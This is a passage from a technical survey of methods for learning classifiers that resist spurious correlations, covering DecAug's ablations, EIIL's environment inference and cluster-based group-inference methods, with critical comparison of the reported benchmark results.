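The ablations, which each remove or change one part of the method, all use PACS. The first row of the table shows the full method, and the multi-task result comes from Bai's thesis.

| Version | Average accuracy on PACS (%) |
|---|---|
| Full DecAug ($\epsilon = 1$, $\lambda^{\text{orth}} = 0.01$) | 82.39 |
| No orthogonality loss | 80.77 |
| Orthogonal features instead of orthogonal gradients | 79.90 |
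| No joining of the two sets of features | 80.61 |
| No perturbation | 79.64 |
| Perturbation with $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 79.36 |
| Perturbation with $\epsilon = 10$ | 80.55 |
| Perturbation with $\epsilon = 100$ | 73.07 |
| Perturbation with $\epsilon = 1{,}000$ | 61.86 |
| Plain multi-task learning | 77.06 |

Perturbation contributes the most. Without it, DecAug is only 0.6 points above ERM, even with both branches and the orthogonality loss. Accuracy also depends on the step length $\epsilon$. A step of 0.01 does no better than no perturbation, and a step of 1,000 lowers accuracy on photos to 41.13%. Someone applying DecAug to a new dataset would need a way to choose $\epsilon$ without seeing the test domain.

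Removing the orthogonality loss lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. A coefficient of 0.0005 gives 80.76%, the same as leaving the loss out, and accuracy rises to 81.83% at 0.001 and 82.39% at 0.01. The ablation doesn't include larger coefficients, which might work better.

In the formulas, the perturbed features affect the loss only through the final classifier, so removing the joining step should also remove the effect of the perturbation. Yet the version without joining scores about a point higher than the version that joins the features without perturbing them. This is likely because unperturbed context features give the final classifier a shortcut, and joining helps only when the perturbation makes that shortcut unreliable. But the difference could be noise, since the paper does not report variation between runs for these experiments.

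The multi-task result shows that the context labels are not useful in themselves. A network trained to predict both class and context, without DecAug's other parts, reached 77.06% accuracy, 2 points below ERM. Bai also tried to remove the context information entirely by adding an adversarial loss that discourages the features from predicting the context, but accuracy fell to 76.37%.

The evidence that the branches separate class from context is mostly visual. Maps of which pixels influence each branch show the category branch focusing on the object, while the context branch also responds to the background. In the thesis, a two-dimensional plot of the context features shows the classes mixed together. Makino and colleagues ran a more direct check on their own two-part method, using a version of Colored MNIST with white test digits. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the two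 representations, then swapped one representation at a time between images. In their examples, swapping the class representation changed the digit, and swapping the environment representation changed the colour. They also found that their method did not need the environment representation in every setting.

### Baselines, tuning and pretraining

Some of the baseline scores are inconsistent. DANN, which trains features so that a second network cannot identify the domain from them, scores 75.59% on NICO animals and 72.23% on vehicles in the paper's table, but 64.77% and 58.16% in its text. DANN is about as good as ERM according to the table but more than 10 points worse according to the text. The AAAI 2021 version by Bai and colleagues has the same contradiction. The thesis omits DANN from its NICO table and raises IRM's scores from 59.17% to 69.63% on animals and from 62.00% to 64.94% on vehicles.

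The PACS table also lists an average of 80.70% for CrossGrad, an earlier method based on gradient perturbations, but its four domain scores average 77.78%, which would put it below ERM. None of these errors changes DecAug's rank, but they make the gaps between the other methods' scores unreliable.

The strength of the ERM baseline matters more. Bai and colleagues took their PACS score for ERM from the JiGen paper instead of tuning ERM themselves. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) found that carefully tuned ERM had a higher average accuracy than the best published methods. Its ERM reached 77.5% on VLCS, a collection of photos from four sources. In Bai's thesis, ERM scores 74.80% on VLCS and DecAug scores 77.84%, so better tuning could account for much of the apparent gain. The comparison is rough because the stronger ERM result came from a larger network.

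According to the thesis, Bai tuned each method on VLCS by trying ten random combinations of settings and choosing among them by test accuracy. This makes every score too optimistic and probably favours methods with more settings to adjust, such as DecAug. On PACS, the headline score of 82.39% is also the highest score in both the coefficient and step-length experiments, which measured accuracy on the test domains.

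The PACS network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that such pretraining can leak information about the test domain, most clearly when that domain resembles ImageNet. In PACS, this should mainly affect photos, where DecAug has no advantage over ERM. But Bai and colleagues report no PACS scores without pretraining, so the effect of pretraining on DecAug's lead is unknown.

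Scores on NICO are even harder to compare between papers. Bai and colleagues report 75.87% for ERM on animals in unseen contexts, using a ResNet-18 that they describe as having no pretraining. Wei and colleagues trained the same type of network from scratch on eight contexts per class and got 28.56% on the other two. Even when they mixed all ten contexts in training and test, it reached only 41.03%. The choice of contexts is unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points. Different training schedules may explain part of it. Pretrained weights might too, if the DecAug paper's description is inaccurate or means only that the network had not been pretrained on NICO itself.

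All of DecAug's main results are average accuracies. Average accuracy is enough for Colored MNIST, where the colour correlation reverses at test time. On NICO, a model could have a good average but recognise one class only in certain contexts. Neither the paper nor the thesis tests DecAug on Waterbirds or CelebA or reports worst-group accuracy, so its results cannot be compared with Group DRO's on those benchmarks. The thesis does compare the two by average accuracy on NICO, where DecAug scores 82.67% and Group DRO 76.10%.

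### Later evidence

The thesis also tests DecAug on Rotated MNIST, where the training digits are rotated by 60 or 90 degrees and the test digits by 180. DecAug scores highest, at 53.87% against 52.84% for ERM. But random guessing would score 50% and label noise limits accuracy to about 75%, so no method in the comparison came close to that limit.

Independent confirmation of the original results is scarce. *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) includes DecAug in its Colored MNIST comparison as a method that needs annotations. However, the 69.6% it reports is copied from the DecAug paper, so it is not an independent reproduction.

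Several methods score higher than DecAug on PACS. *NAS-OoD* (2021) reports 82.80% for L2A-OT, which generates images in new styles, and 84.23% for its own method, which searches for a network design that performs well on synthetic images. *Learning to Augment via Implicit Differentiation for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 83.7% for MixStyle, another method that augments features, and 85.0% for MixStyle with a learned image augmentation added. These differences are small enough that training details could explain some of them.

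In later work, *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Zou and colleagues argue that altering the input images produces too little variety, so they augment features across domains. *Decompose and Compose* (2024) keeps DecAug's general plan of separating an image's core content from the rest and recombining them, but trains without group labels or any information about the spurious feature. It uses an ERM model's activation maps, which show the image regions behind a prediction, to identify the core parts of each image. It then combines parts of different images and retrains the model on the results. Without labels, the method has to work out whether the ERM model relies mainly on the object or the background, which depends on how strong the spurious correlation is and how easy each is to classify.

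## EIIL: inferring environments from a biased reference model

A model that relies on a shortcut makes most of its errors on bias-conflicting examples, so those errors can stand in for annotations. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager and colleagues, trains a reference model with ERM that is biased toward the spurious attribute, then uses its outputs to divide the training data into two environments. A method that would otherwise need annotations, such as IRM or Group DRO, then trains on those environments.

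Lin and colleagues' impossibility proof still applies to EIIL. Creager (2023) accepts in the doctoral thesis *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* that the method offers no "free lunch". EIIL replaces the annotators' knowledge with the assumption that the reference model is biased toward the spurious feature.

### Searching for the worst environments

IRM takes the environments as given and looks for a model with a low invariance penalty. EIIL first solves the reverse problem, keeping the model fixed and looking for environments in which its penalty is as high as possible:

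1. Train a reference model $\tilde{\Phi}$, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(1)$ of belonging to environment 1 and $q_i(2) = 1 - q_i(1)$ of belonging to environment 2, starting from random values.
3. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent to maximize the reference model's penalty.
4. Draw each example's environment at random according to its final probabilities.
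5. Train a new model from scratch on these environments with IRM or Group DRO.

The third step solves

$$\max_{q} \sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} \tilde{R}^e(w \cdot \tilde{\Phi}, q) \right\|, \qquad \tilde{R}^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} q_i(e)\, \ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $w$ is the same dummy multiplier as in IRMv1. Because the assignments are probabilities, the penalty changes smoothly with them, which makes gradient ascent possible. The objective leaves out IRMv1's average-loss term, since the only aim at this stage is to violate invariance.

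The formula also shows what kind of split the search favours. With two classes, labels of $y = \pm 1$ and the usual cross-entropy loss, an example with reference output $z$ contributes the following gradient, multiplied by its probability of belonging to the environment:

$$g = -\frac{yz}{1 + e^{yz}}$$

This derivative is negative when the prediction is correct, because scaling the outputs up would lower the loss, and positive when the prediction is wrong. Contributions of opposite sign cancel within an environment, so the total penalty is highest when one environment holds all the correct predictions and the other holds all the errors. If the reference model makes no errors, every split gives the same total, so the search has no basis for choosing one.

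### The binning shortcut

Gradient ascent converges slowly on large datasets, so Creager and colleagues used a quicker method for CivilComments. It sorts examples into bins by the reference model's output, then puts one class from each bin in the first environment and the other class in the second, which violates invariance as strongly as any split can. Suppose the reference model gives 100 comments a 90% chance of being toxic, and 90 of them are. Those 90 go into one environment and the remaining 10 into the other, so comments with the same output are all toxic in one environment and all non-toxic in the other.

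A very confident reference model's predictions fall into only two bins, one for each class it predicts. If the examples whose label matches the prediction go into the first environment in both bins, the two environments separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

However, the binning rule does not determine which environment each class goes to within a bin. Sending the toxic comments to the first environment in both bins would violate invariance just as strongly but split the data by class. IRM could not use that split, because no representation has the same expected label in an all-toxic environment and an all-non-toxic one. The gradient objective can distinguish the two splits. For a colour-only reference model on Colored MNIST, the objective is zero when the data are split by class, because the contributions of correct and incorrect predictions cancel within each class.

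Creager and colleagues observed that binning consistently split CivilComments by the reference model's errors, and that gradient ascent did no better on that dataset. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy was 69.0% with binning and 68.4% with gradient ascent. The similar results are unsurprising because both methods favour the same split.

### Proposition 1 on 1,000 images

Proposition 1 of the EIIL paper describes the ideal case, in which the reference model uses only the spurious attribute. The split that most violates invariance then puts examples whose attribute agrees with the label in one environment and those whose attribute disagrees with it in the other. The proof covers binary features and labels.

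Take 1,000 training images from Colored MNIST, half from each supplied environment, and a reference model that follows colour exactly. It classifies 850 images correctly and 150 incorrectly, which gives the following environments:

| Environment | Images | Colour matches label | Shape matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied, first | 500 | 80% | 75% |
| Supplied, second | 500 | 90% | 75% |
| Inferred, first | 850 | 100% | 75% |
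| Inferred, second | 150 | 0% | 75% |

Shape stays 75% reliable in both inferred environments because the label flips and colour flips are independent. On average, it matches the label in 637.5 of the 850 images and 112.5 of the 150. A model could use the same shape rule in both environments but would need opposite colour rules.

Creager and colleagues measure this contrast by comparing the expected label, coded as 0 or 1, for images of the same colour in different environments. The difference is 0.1 between the supplied environments and 1, the maximum, between the inferred ones. EIIL's objective is also higher for the inferred environments. For a colour-only model with the best possible confidence, its value is about 0.44 for the inferred environments and 0.09 for the supplied ones.

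The calculation depends on the reference model predicting from colour. If it predicted from shape instead, colour would be equally reliable in both inferred environments, and IRM would learn to discard shape.

### Results on four datasets

Creager and colleagues compared EIIL with ERM on four datasets. On three of them, they also compared it with a method that used annotations. The last column shows how much of the gap between ERM and the annotation-based method was closed by EIIL.

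| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | Training with annotations | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM) | 106% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (Group DRO) | 76% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (Group DRO) | 66% |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1 | 78.8 | not tested | – |

For Colored MNIST, "Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" merged the two training environments into one set of 50,000 images and discarded the environment labels. It then trained a small network by ERM, used it to infer two environments, and trained a second network of the same design on them with IRM. EIIL scored 2.9 points higher than IRM did with the supplied environments, and the standard deviations over ten runs were 2.7 and 2.3. The lead is therefore probably real but small, and it was only 0.8 points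 in the rerun by Lin and colleagues. A network given only grey digits scored 72.6%, so EIIL closed 93% of the gap between ERM and this network.

Replacing the ERM reference with a hand-coded rule that used only colour gave 68.0%, so ordinary training had already produced a model that was biased enough. That outcome depends on the dataset's high label noise.

A model can score well on the Colored MNIST test set without having learned shape. Creager and colleagues also tested Learning from Failure, which trains a biased and a debiased model side by side and gives more weight to examples that the biased one does poorly on. With its default setting, Learning from Failure scored 90.0% at test but 15.0% in training, because it had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour indicates. EIIL scored 73.7% in training and 68.4% at test, which is close to what a shape-based model would get.

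On Waterbirds, the reference model was a pretrained network after a single pass through the data, because longer training made the inferred environments less useful. Most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land ended up in the same inferred environment. Training with Group DRO on the two environments raised worst-group accuracy by 18.4 points over ERM, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%. Sagawa and colleagues reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy with annotations by also adjusting for group size, which is better than the annotated result used for comparison. EIIL closed 61% of the gap between ERM and that score.

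Even a perfect split would give Group DRO less information than the group labels do. The second environment would contain 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so a model could do fairly well on it while failing on the rarest group. This may explain part of the remaining gap.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) checks the inferred environments directly. For each class, it compares a minority group's share of one environment with its share of the other and finds a significant difference in most cases.

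The CivilComments result is weaker evidence for environment inference than it appears in the table. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model that led to the best final performance on validation data with group labels. That model was a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label, so separating its correct predictions from its errors splits the comments by class. EIIL was therefore equivalent to Group DRO with toxic and non-toxic comments as its two groups, and it inferred nothing about demographic identities. The gain of 5.4 points must have come from balancing the classes, like the gain from balanced sampling in *WILDS*.

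Adult-Confounded is a modified version of a dataset of 48,842 US census records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Creager and colleagues resampled the records so that 94% of men and 6% of women in the training data have high incomes, among both Black and non-Black people. The test data reverse these percentages, so a rule based only on sex would score 94% in training and 6% at test. EIIL scored 78.8% at test, well above both ERM and adversarially reweighted learning (ARL). ARL, which trains a second network to find the kinds of examples the main model does badly on and gives them more weight, scored 61.3%. For each method, Creager and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, so all three scores are optimistic. They did not test a method that used the race and sex labels, so the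 results don't show how EIIL compares with one.

Lin and colleagues' own experiments gave more mixed results. One task was to detect smiling in CelebA portraits, with gender as the spurious attribute. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% for ERM, 50.5% for EIIL and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels, so EIIL closed only 11% of the gap between ERM and IRM. When they trained models to recognise land cover types from satellite data and tested them on Africa, which the training data excluded, EIIL scored 64.8% and ERM 58.3%. When they trained models to predict the prices of houses built before 1950 and tested them on newer houses, EIIL's mean squared error was about twice ERM's. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to EIIL's first stage, because nothing guarantees that the reference model will learn only the spurious features.

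### Why inferred environments can beat supplied ones

Supplied environments record where the data came from, and nobody chose them to make the shortcut easy to detect. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that small differences between environments, such as those in Colored MNIST, are hard to estimate from limited data, whatever the method. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, derive an estimation error proportional to $1/\gamma^2$ for one class of distribution shifts, where $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ. Halving that difference would quadruple the error.

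Inferred environments also make IRM less dependent on its penalty strength $\lambda$. Kamath and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $\lambda$. In their simplified Colored MNIST with the supplied environments, the shape predictor has a lower IRMv1 loss than the best colour predictor for the pooled data only when $\lambda$ is above about 25. With the inferred environments, the shape predictor has the lower loss even when $\lambda$ is zero, with a total of 0.75 compared with 1.49 for the same colour predictor.

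This happens because IRM adds up the average loss of each environment, so the 150 images in the smaller one count as much as the 850 in the larger one. With that weighting, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time and no longer helps predict it. EIIL therefore gets part of its benefit in the same way as group reweighting.

An ablation on Adult-Confounded separates the two effects. IRM with randomly assigned environments scored 17.6% at test. Using EIIL's environments without the invariance penalty raised the score to 69.2% by changing only the weighting. Adding the penalty raised it to 79.8%, so the weighting accounted for about five sixths of the improvement.

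EIIL also did better than IRM with supplied environments in a small regression experiment. The target was the sum of a core feature and noise whose strength varied between the supplied environments, and a second feature was the target plus more noise. An ideal model would give the core feature a weight of 1 and the second feature 0. The squared error in the core feature's weight was 0.83 for ERM, 0.67 for IRM with the supplied environments and 0.15 for EIIL.

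Group DRO can benefit from inferred environments even more than IRM. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) infers environments with two networks, each trained on a random half of the data. During training, when the network that has not seen an example confidently gives a wrong answer, the method often replaces the example's label with that answer. This makes both networks rely more heavily on the shortcut. After training, any example that either network misclassifies goes into the second environment.

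On Colored MNIST, Group DRO reached 10.1% worst-group accuracy with the supplied environments and 69.7% with environments inferred by XRM. With the supplied environments, minimizing the worst loss still favours colour over shape. In an ideal inferred split, predicting from colour is always wrong in one environment, so shape becomes the better choice.

But Colored MNIST is unusual. Across the other six datasets Pezeshki and colleagues tested, Group DRO averaged 80.1% with human annotations and 79.5% with XRM's environments. Inferred environments can clearly outperform supplied ones that suit the training method badly, but they are unlikely to improve much on good group labels.

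### Several shortcuts and unequal classes

Splitting the data by the reference model's errors may expose only one spurious feature. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that this happens when the data has two spurious features that differ in strength and are independent of each other within each class.

Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of images, a small patch in the corner in 80%, and shape in 75%. A reference model that uses only colour and the patch will follow colour whenever the two conflict, so its errors are the images in which colour disagrees with the label. The patch is still 80% reliable in both of the resulting environments, just as shape is still 75% reliable. An invariant learner can therefore use the patch to lower its loss.

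Chen and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with both colour and patches. When they chose settings using validation data that resembled the training data, EIIL with IRM scored 50.6% at test, the same as ERM. With validation data that resembled the test data, EIIL scored 63.6% and ERM 54.5%, while a model that used only shape could have reached about 75%. Replacing EIIL's inferred environments with the exact majority and minority split gave almost the same results, so the problem was the type of split rather than errors in inferring it.

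Different class proportions across environments can cause a separate problem. If one environment contains mostly one class and the other mostly the opposite class, the expected label for the same core features will differ between them, and the IRM penalty will penalize even a model that ignores the spurious attribute. A split by errors avoids this only when the reference model has a similar error rate on every class. On Waterbirds, a background-only model would meet this requirement, since waterbirds would make up about 23% of both environments. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio of the first class to the second was 2.87 in one inferred environment and 0.17 in the other.

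SCILL, a method proposed in the same paper, addresses both problems. It keeps dividing the data by the reference model's output until that output no longer predicts the label within any group, then reweights the examples so that every group has the same class proportions. The experiments used MultiNLI for training and HANS for testing. HANS is a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are not a reliable sign that one sentence follows from the other. With IRM as the final stage and validation data that resembled the training data, SCILL scored 69.1%, against 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM. Correcting only the class proportions in EIIL's environments gave 63.9%, so class imbalance was not the only obstacle on this dataset.

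Another way to extend EIIL is to update the environments as the model improves, since a single split made before training cannot account for shortcuts the new model learns later. Creager and colleagues tried alternating between the two stages but saw no benefit. An early version that repeated the whole procedure was unstable, although Creager reports that Mishra and Liu later got repetition to work. *ProME* (2026) also drops the two separate stages and constructs environments as part of learning the representation.

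## Inferring groups and environments from learned representations

A reference model that fits all its training data, like the fully trained Waterbirds network, makes no training errors that could be used to sort the examples into groups. Its representation, the vector of features it computes before its last layer, may still contain group information. The last layer classifies correctly as long as waterbirds are on one side of a boundary and landbirds are on the other, so a waterbird on land can be on the correct side even if its representation is closer to those of other pictures of land than to those of most waterbirds.

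*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) examined a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, which reached 95% training accuracy. Among the non-blond faces, people with beards and young people occupied separate regions of the network's representation, although it had never received labels for beards or age.

Most methods that use this structure rely on k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its examples. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The user has to choose $k$ in advance.

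### Sampling environments from clusters

In 2025 the same three researchers used clusters to build environments for IRM. Le and colleagues trained a network by ERM on Colored MNIST and divided its representation into eight clusters. They measured each cluster's purity, the share of its images that have its most common colour or its most common label. The table shows purity for three strengths of the colour correlation.

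| Images whose colour disagrees with the label | Colour purity (%) | Label purity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.00 | 87.25 |
| 15% | 99.99 | 85.13 |
| 20% | 96.25 | 90.65 |

The standard training data correspond to the middle row. There each cluster contains almost only one colour, and its label purity is about what a split by colour alone would give. In a red cluster, the images with the less common label are therefore the bias-conflicting ones. The method collects them as follows:

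1. Train a network by ERM and compute the representation of every training image.
2. Divide the representations into eight clusters with k-means.
3. In each cluster, put the images with the less common label into a minority set, $D_m$.
4. Draw an equal number of images with the more common label from the same cluster, and combine them with the minority images to form a balanced set, $D_{\text{balance}}$.
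5. Train a new network with IRM, using $D_m$ and $D_{\text{balance}}$ as the two environments.

If the clusters followed colour exactly and ignored shape, $D_m$ would hold 7,500 of the 50,000 training images, and colour would always disagree with the label. $D_{\text{balance}}$ would hold 15,000, and colour would agree with the label half the time. Shape would stay 75% reliable in both. Colour's reliability would differ by 50 percentage points between these environments, compared with 10 between the supplied ones, but 35,000 bias-aligned images would go unused.

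The next table gives accuracy on the standard test set. Le and colleagues copied the scores for DecAug, EIIL and IRM with supplied environments from the original papers and ran the other methods themselves.

| Method | Needs environment labels | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 16.9 ± 0.5 |
| ERM on $D_{\text{balance}}$ | no | 65.7 ± 0.7 |
| IRM, supplied environments | yes | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
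| IRM, environments from clusters | no | 68.0 ± 1.1 |
| EIIL | no | 68.4 ± 2.7 |
| DecAug | yes | 69.6 ± 2.0 |
| Network given only grey digits | not applicable | 72.7 ± 0.3 |

The four invariant-learning scores differ by at most 2.7 points, which is no more than the largest standard deviation among them, so they do not support a ranking. DecAug's score also includes the IRM penalty. The table does establish that clustering can replace the environment labels on this dataset.

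Most of the improvement comes from balancing the data. ERM on $D_{\text{balance}}$ gains 48.8 points over ordinary ERM, and IRM adds another 2.3. Reweighting was also responsible for most of EIIL's gain on the census data.

To check that IRM had not simply learned the reversed colour rule, Le and colleagues varied the share of test images whose colour disagrees with the label from 10% to 90%. ERM trained on the two sets combined became more accurate as that share rose, as expected of a model that has partly learned the reversed rule. Colour would disagree with the label in about two thirds of the combined data. IRM's accuracy stayed nearly constant and was always higher than that of ERM trained on a hand-balanced sample.

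IRM did better still, at about 73%, with two hand-made environments, one where colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time and one where it disagreed 90% of the time. That matches the network trained on grey digits, so the cluster-based environments could be improved. Le and colleagues leave open the question of which conditions make environments useful.

### What the reference model must still provide

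The method still needs a reference model, since the clusters come from a network trained by ERM. It removes the need to stop that network's training early or have access to earlier versions of it. But the network's representation must separate examples by the spurious attribute more strongly than by the label, even though Le and colleagues say that the method places no restrictions on the network.

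The purity table shows this condition weakening. When colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images, colour is only slightly more reliable than shape. A split by colour alone would then have a label purity of 80%, but the measured purity is 90.65%. If that is an average over all images, the minority set can hold at most 9.35% of the data, less than half of the bias-conflicting images. The paper reports no test accuracy for environments built from this network.

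In the Colored MNIST experiment, the reference model scored 16.9% at test, so its predictions closely followed colour. Its errors would probably have identified many of the same images as its representations did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that representations can be used to infer groups when predictions can't.

*Out of Spuriousity* provides a better test, because its main CelebA model had a training accuracy of about 99%. In an experiment with a smaller network, Le and colleagues changed only how they grouped the images for their debiasing procedure. Worst-group accuracy was 64.9% with groups based on the errors of an early-stopped model, 84.8% with the true gender labels, and 89.6% with clusters. This is direct evidence that a representation can be more informative than errors, though it comes from only one dataset and a procedure designed for clusters.

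### Pruning a network with the help of clusters

That procedure, PruSC, does not train a new model. It looks for a smaller network inside the biased one that relies less on the spurious attribute:

1. Cluster the training images by their representations, again with $k = 8$.
2. Call a cluster dominated by a class if at least 90% of its images belong to that class, and treat images of other classes inside it as hard cases.
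3. Build a class-balanced sample, typically a tenth of the training data, from all the hard cases and an even draw from the remaining suitable clusters.
4. Freeze the weights and learn which of them to remove, using a loss that moves images of the same class in different clusters closer together and images in the same cluster further apart.
5. Train the remaining network, about half the original weights, on the balanced sample for a few more passes.

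The 90% threshold would exclude many clusters in Colored MNIST, where label purity averages about 85%. The later sampling method drops the threshold and takes the less common label in every cluster.

PruSC raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 49.7% to 89.7%, close to Group DRO's 88.7%. Both the clusters and the pruning loss contributed to the gain. In the smaller network, retraining only the last layer on the balanced sample gave 79.5%, and pruning without the loss that breaks up clusters gave 41.8%.

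In ISIC, a collection of skin images, nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant case does. No method can therefore find examples of the group "malignant with patch" in the training data. Le and colleagues added patches to malignant test images and found that the pruning loss raised accuracy on this group from 34.4% to 75.1%. This is probably because the loss moves benign images with and without patches closer together, which makes the patch less useful for predicting the class.

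Waterbirds was harder. PruSC raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 82.5%, compared with 87.0% for Group DRO. Retraining the last layer on the cluster-based sample gave only 75.5%, whereas Le and colleagues cite an earlier result of 92.6% for the same kind of retraining on a class-balanced sample of the validation set, whose backgrounds are balanced. The lower accuracy therefore came from the sample, probably because the clusters had failed to isolate enough of the 56 waterbirds on land.

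### Pseudo-attributes and cluster weights

Clusters can also determine how much each example counts in the training loss. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2021) introduced one such method, BPA (bias pseudo-attribute). It assumes that images in the same class that share some other attribute have similar representations, so each cluster can stand in for a value of the unknown attribute.

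BPA first trains an ordinary network for 100 passes through the data and applies k-means to the representations within each class. It then trains a second network in which every example in cluster $k$ has the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\text{average loss in cluster } k}{N_k}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of examples in the cluster. The loss comes from the second network, so the weights change as it learns. Adding up the weights in a cluster gives its average loss, whatever its size. If two clusters contained exactly the 1,057 waterbirds on water and the 56 on land, and had the same average loss, each bird on land would count about 19 times as much. If the smaller cluster had twice the loss, each would count about 38 times as much.

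On CelebA, BPA raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 41.0% to 82.5%, compared with 87.9% for Group DRO with gender labels. Weighting by size alone gave 76.6%, and weighting by loss alone gave 57.4%. On Waterbirds the increase was smaller, from 62.4% to 71.4%, while Group DRO reached 80.8%.

Seo and colleagues also trained models to recognise 26 CelebA attributes correlated with gender. Average worst-group accuracy was 36.8% for ordinary training, 67.8% for BPA and 68.0% for Group DRO. Giving rare classes more weight, without clustering, reached 58.0%. This method uses only the class labels, yet it achieved about two thirds of BPA's average gain over ordinary training. Hair colour was an exception, since class weighting reached only 53.6%.

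BPA can be trained without specifying which attribute causes the spurious correlation, which is an advantage over Group DRO. When Seo and colleagues defined groups by gender and a second attribute, such as heavy makeup or age, BPA classified hair colour with an average accuracy of 90.8% across groups, compared with 87.8% for Group DRO. BPA used a single model for all these tests, while Group DRO needed a new one for each pair of attributes.

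### Distance from the class average

Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF) replaces k-means with a simpler measurement. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that a strong spurious feature spreads a class out, so its bias-conflicting examples lie closer to the average of another class than to that of their own.

Their model of the data shows when this happens. The label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are each plus or minus 1, and they agree with probability $\rho$. Each example's representation consists of a spurious part $Ba$, a core part $y$ and random noise, so $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core one. The average of class $y$ is then $(2\rho - 1)By$ in the spurious part, $y$ in the core part and zero in the noise. Subtracting an example's squared distance to the other class's average from its squared distance to its own gives

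$$d = -4\left[1 + (2\rho - 1)B^2\,ay\right]$$

For a bias-aligned example, $ay = 1$ and $d$ is always negative, so the example is closer to its own class. For a bias-conflicting example, $ay = -1$, and $d$ is positive whenever $(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$, which puts the example closer to the other class. The spurious feature must therefore be about 1.05 times as strong as the core one when the correlation is 95%, and about 1.41 times as strong when it is 75%. Below that threshold, every example is closer to its own class, so the method finds no bias-conflicting examples.

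NSF has four steps:

1. Within each class, separate the examples that lie closer to another class's average from those that do not.
2. Average each part, then take the midpoint of the two averages. In the model, the spurious parts are $B$ and $-B$, so they cancel, while the core part remains.
3. Learn a rescaling of the individual features that moves every example towards its class's midpoint. This shrinks features that vary within a class.
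4. Train a new last layer on the rescaled features, drawing equally from the two parts.

The first step of NSF amounts to collecting the errors of a classifier that assigns each example to the nearest class average, so NSF resembles error-based methods. Its advantage is that this classifier is too simple to memorise individual examples, although the network that produced the features may have memorised them.

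NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA, from 68.1% to 73.1% on MultiNLI and from 57.1% to 79.5% on CivilComments. Its average across the four datasets, 82.0%, equals Group DRO's, but only because NSF leads by almost 10 points on CivilComments, where class imbalance explains much of the original gap. On the other three datasets, NSF averages 82.8% and Group DRO averages 86.0%.

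The Waterbirds result also does not fit the theory well. Li and colleagues learned the rescaling with data from the balanced validation set, where $\rho$ is 0.5, so the condition $(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$ cannot hold however strong the background feature is. The theorem does not explain why replacing the two parts of the split with random examples lowered worst-group accuracy to 74.0%.

### Clusters in shallow layers

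In *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CelebA attributes, froze it, and tested how well a linear classifier could predict gender from each layer's representations. Gender was generally easier to predict from the shallow layers, which are closer to the input. Debiasify therefore assumes that spurious attributes are simple features that form clusters early in the network, while deeper layers hold more complex features that predict the class better.

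The method adds a second classifier halfway through the network and trains both classifiers for a few passes. Within each class, it clusters the shallow features. It then continues training with a loss that makes each cluster's distribution of shallow features resemble the whole class's distribution of deep features, so a face with a double chin should end up with similar shallow features whether the person is a man or a woman. Another loss term keeps the two classifiers' predictions close.

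Worst-group accuracy for recognising double chins rose from 21.3% to 78.7%, compared with 67.8% for BPA and 72.9% for Group DRO. On Fitzpatrick, a set of skin images in which skin tone is the spurious attribute, it rose from 36.7% to 59.2%.

The clusters explain only part of these gains. Without the cluster-matching loss, Debiasify uses no clusters, yet it still scored 69.9% on double chins and 46.5% on Fitzpatrick. Most of the improvement on double chins must therefore come from the second classifier, the term linking the two classifiers, or other differences from the baseline. When Bayasi and colleagues replaced the clusters with the true attribute labels, worst-group accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.5 points on Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks but fell by 4.5 points on Fitzpatrick, so the clusters were a good substitute for labels in this method.

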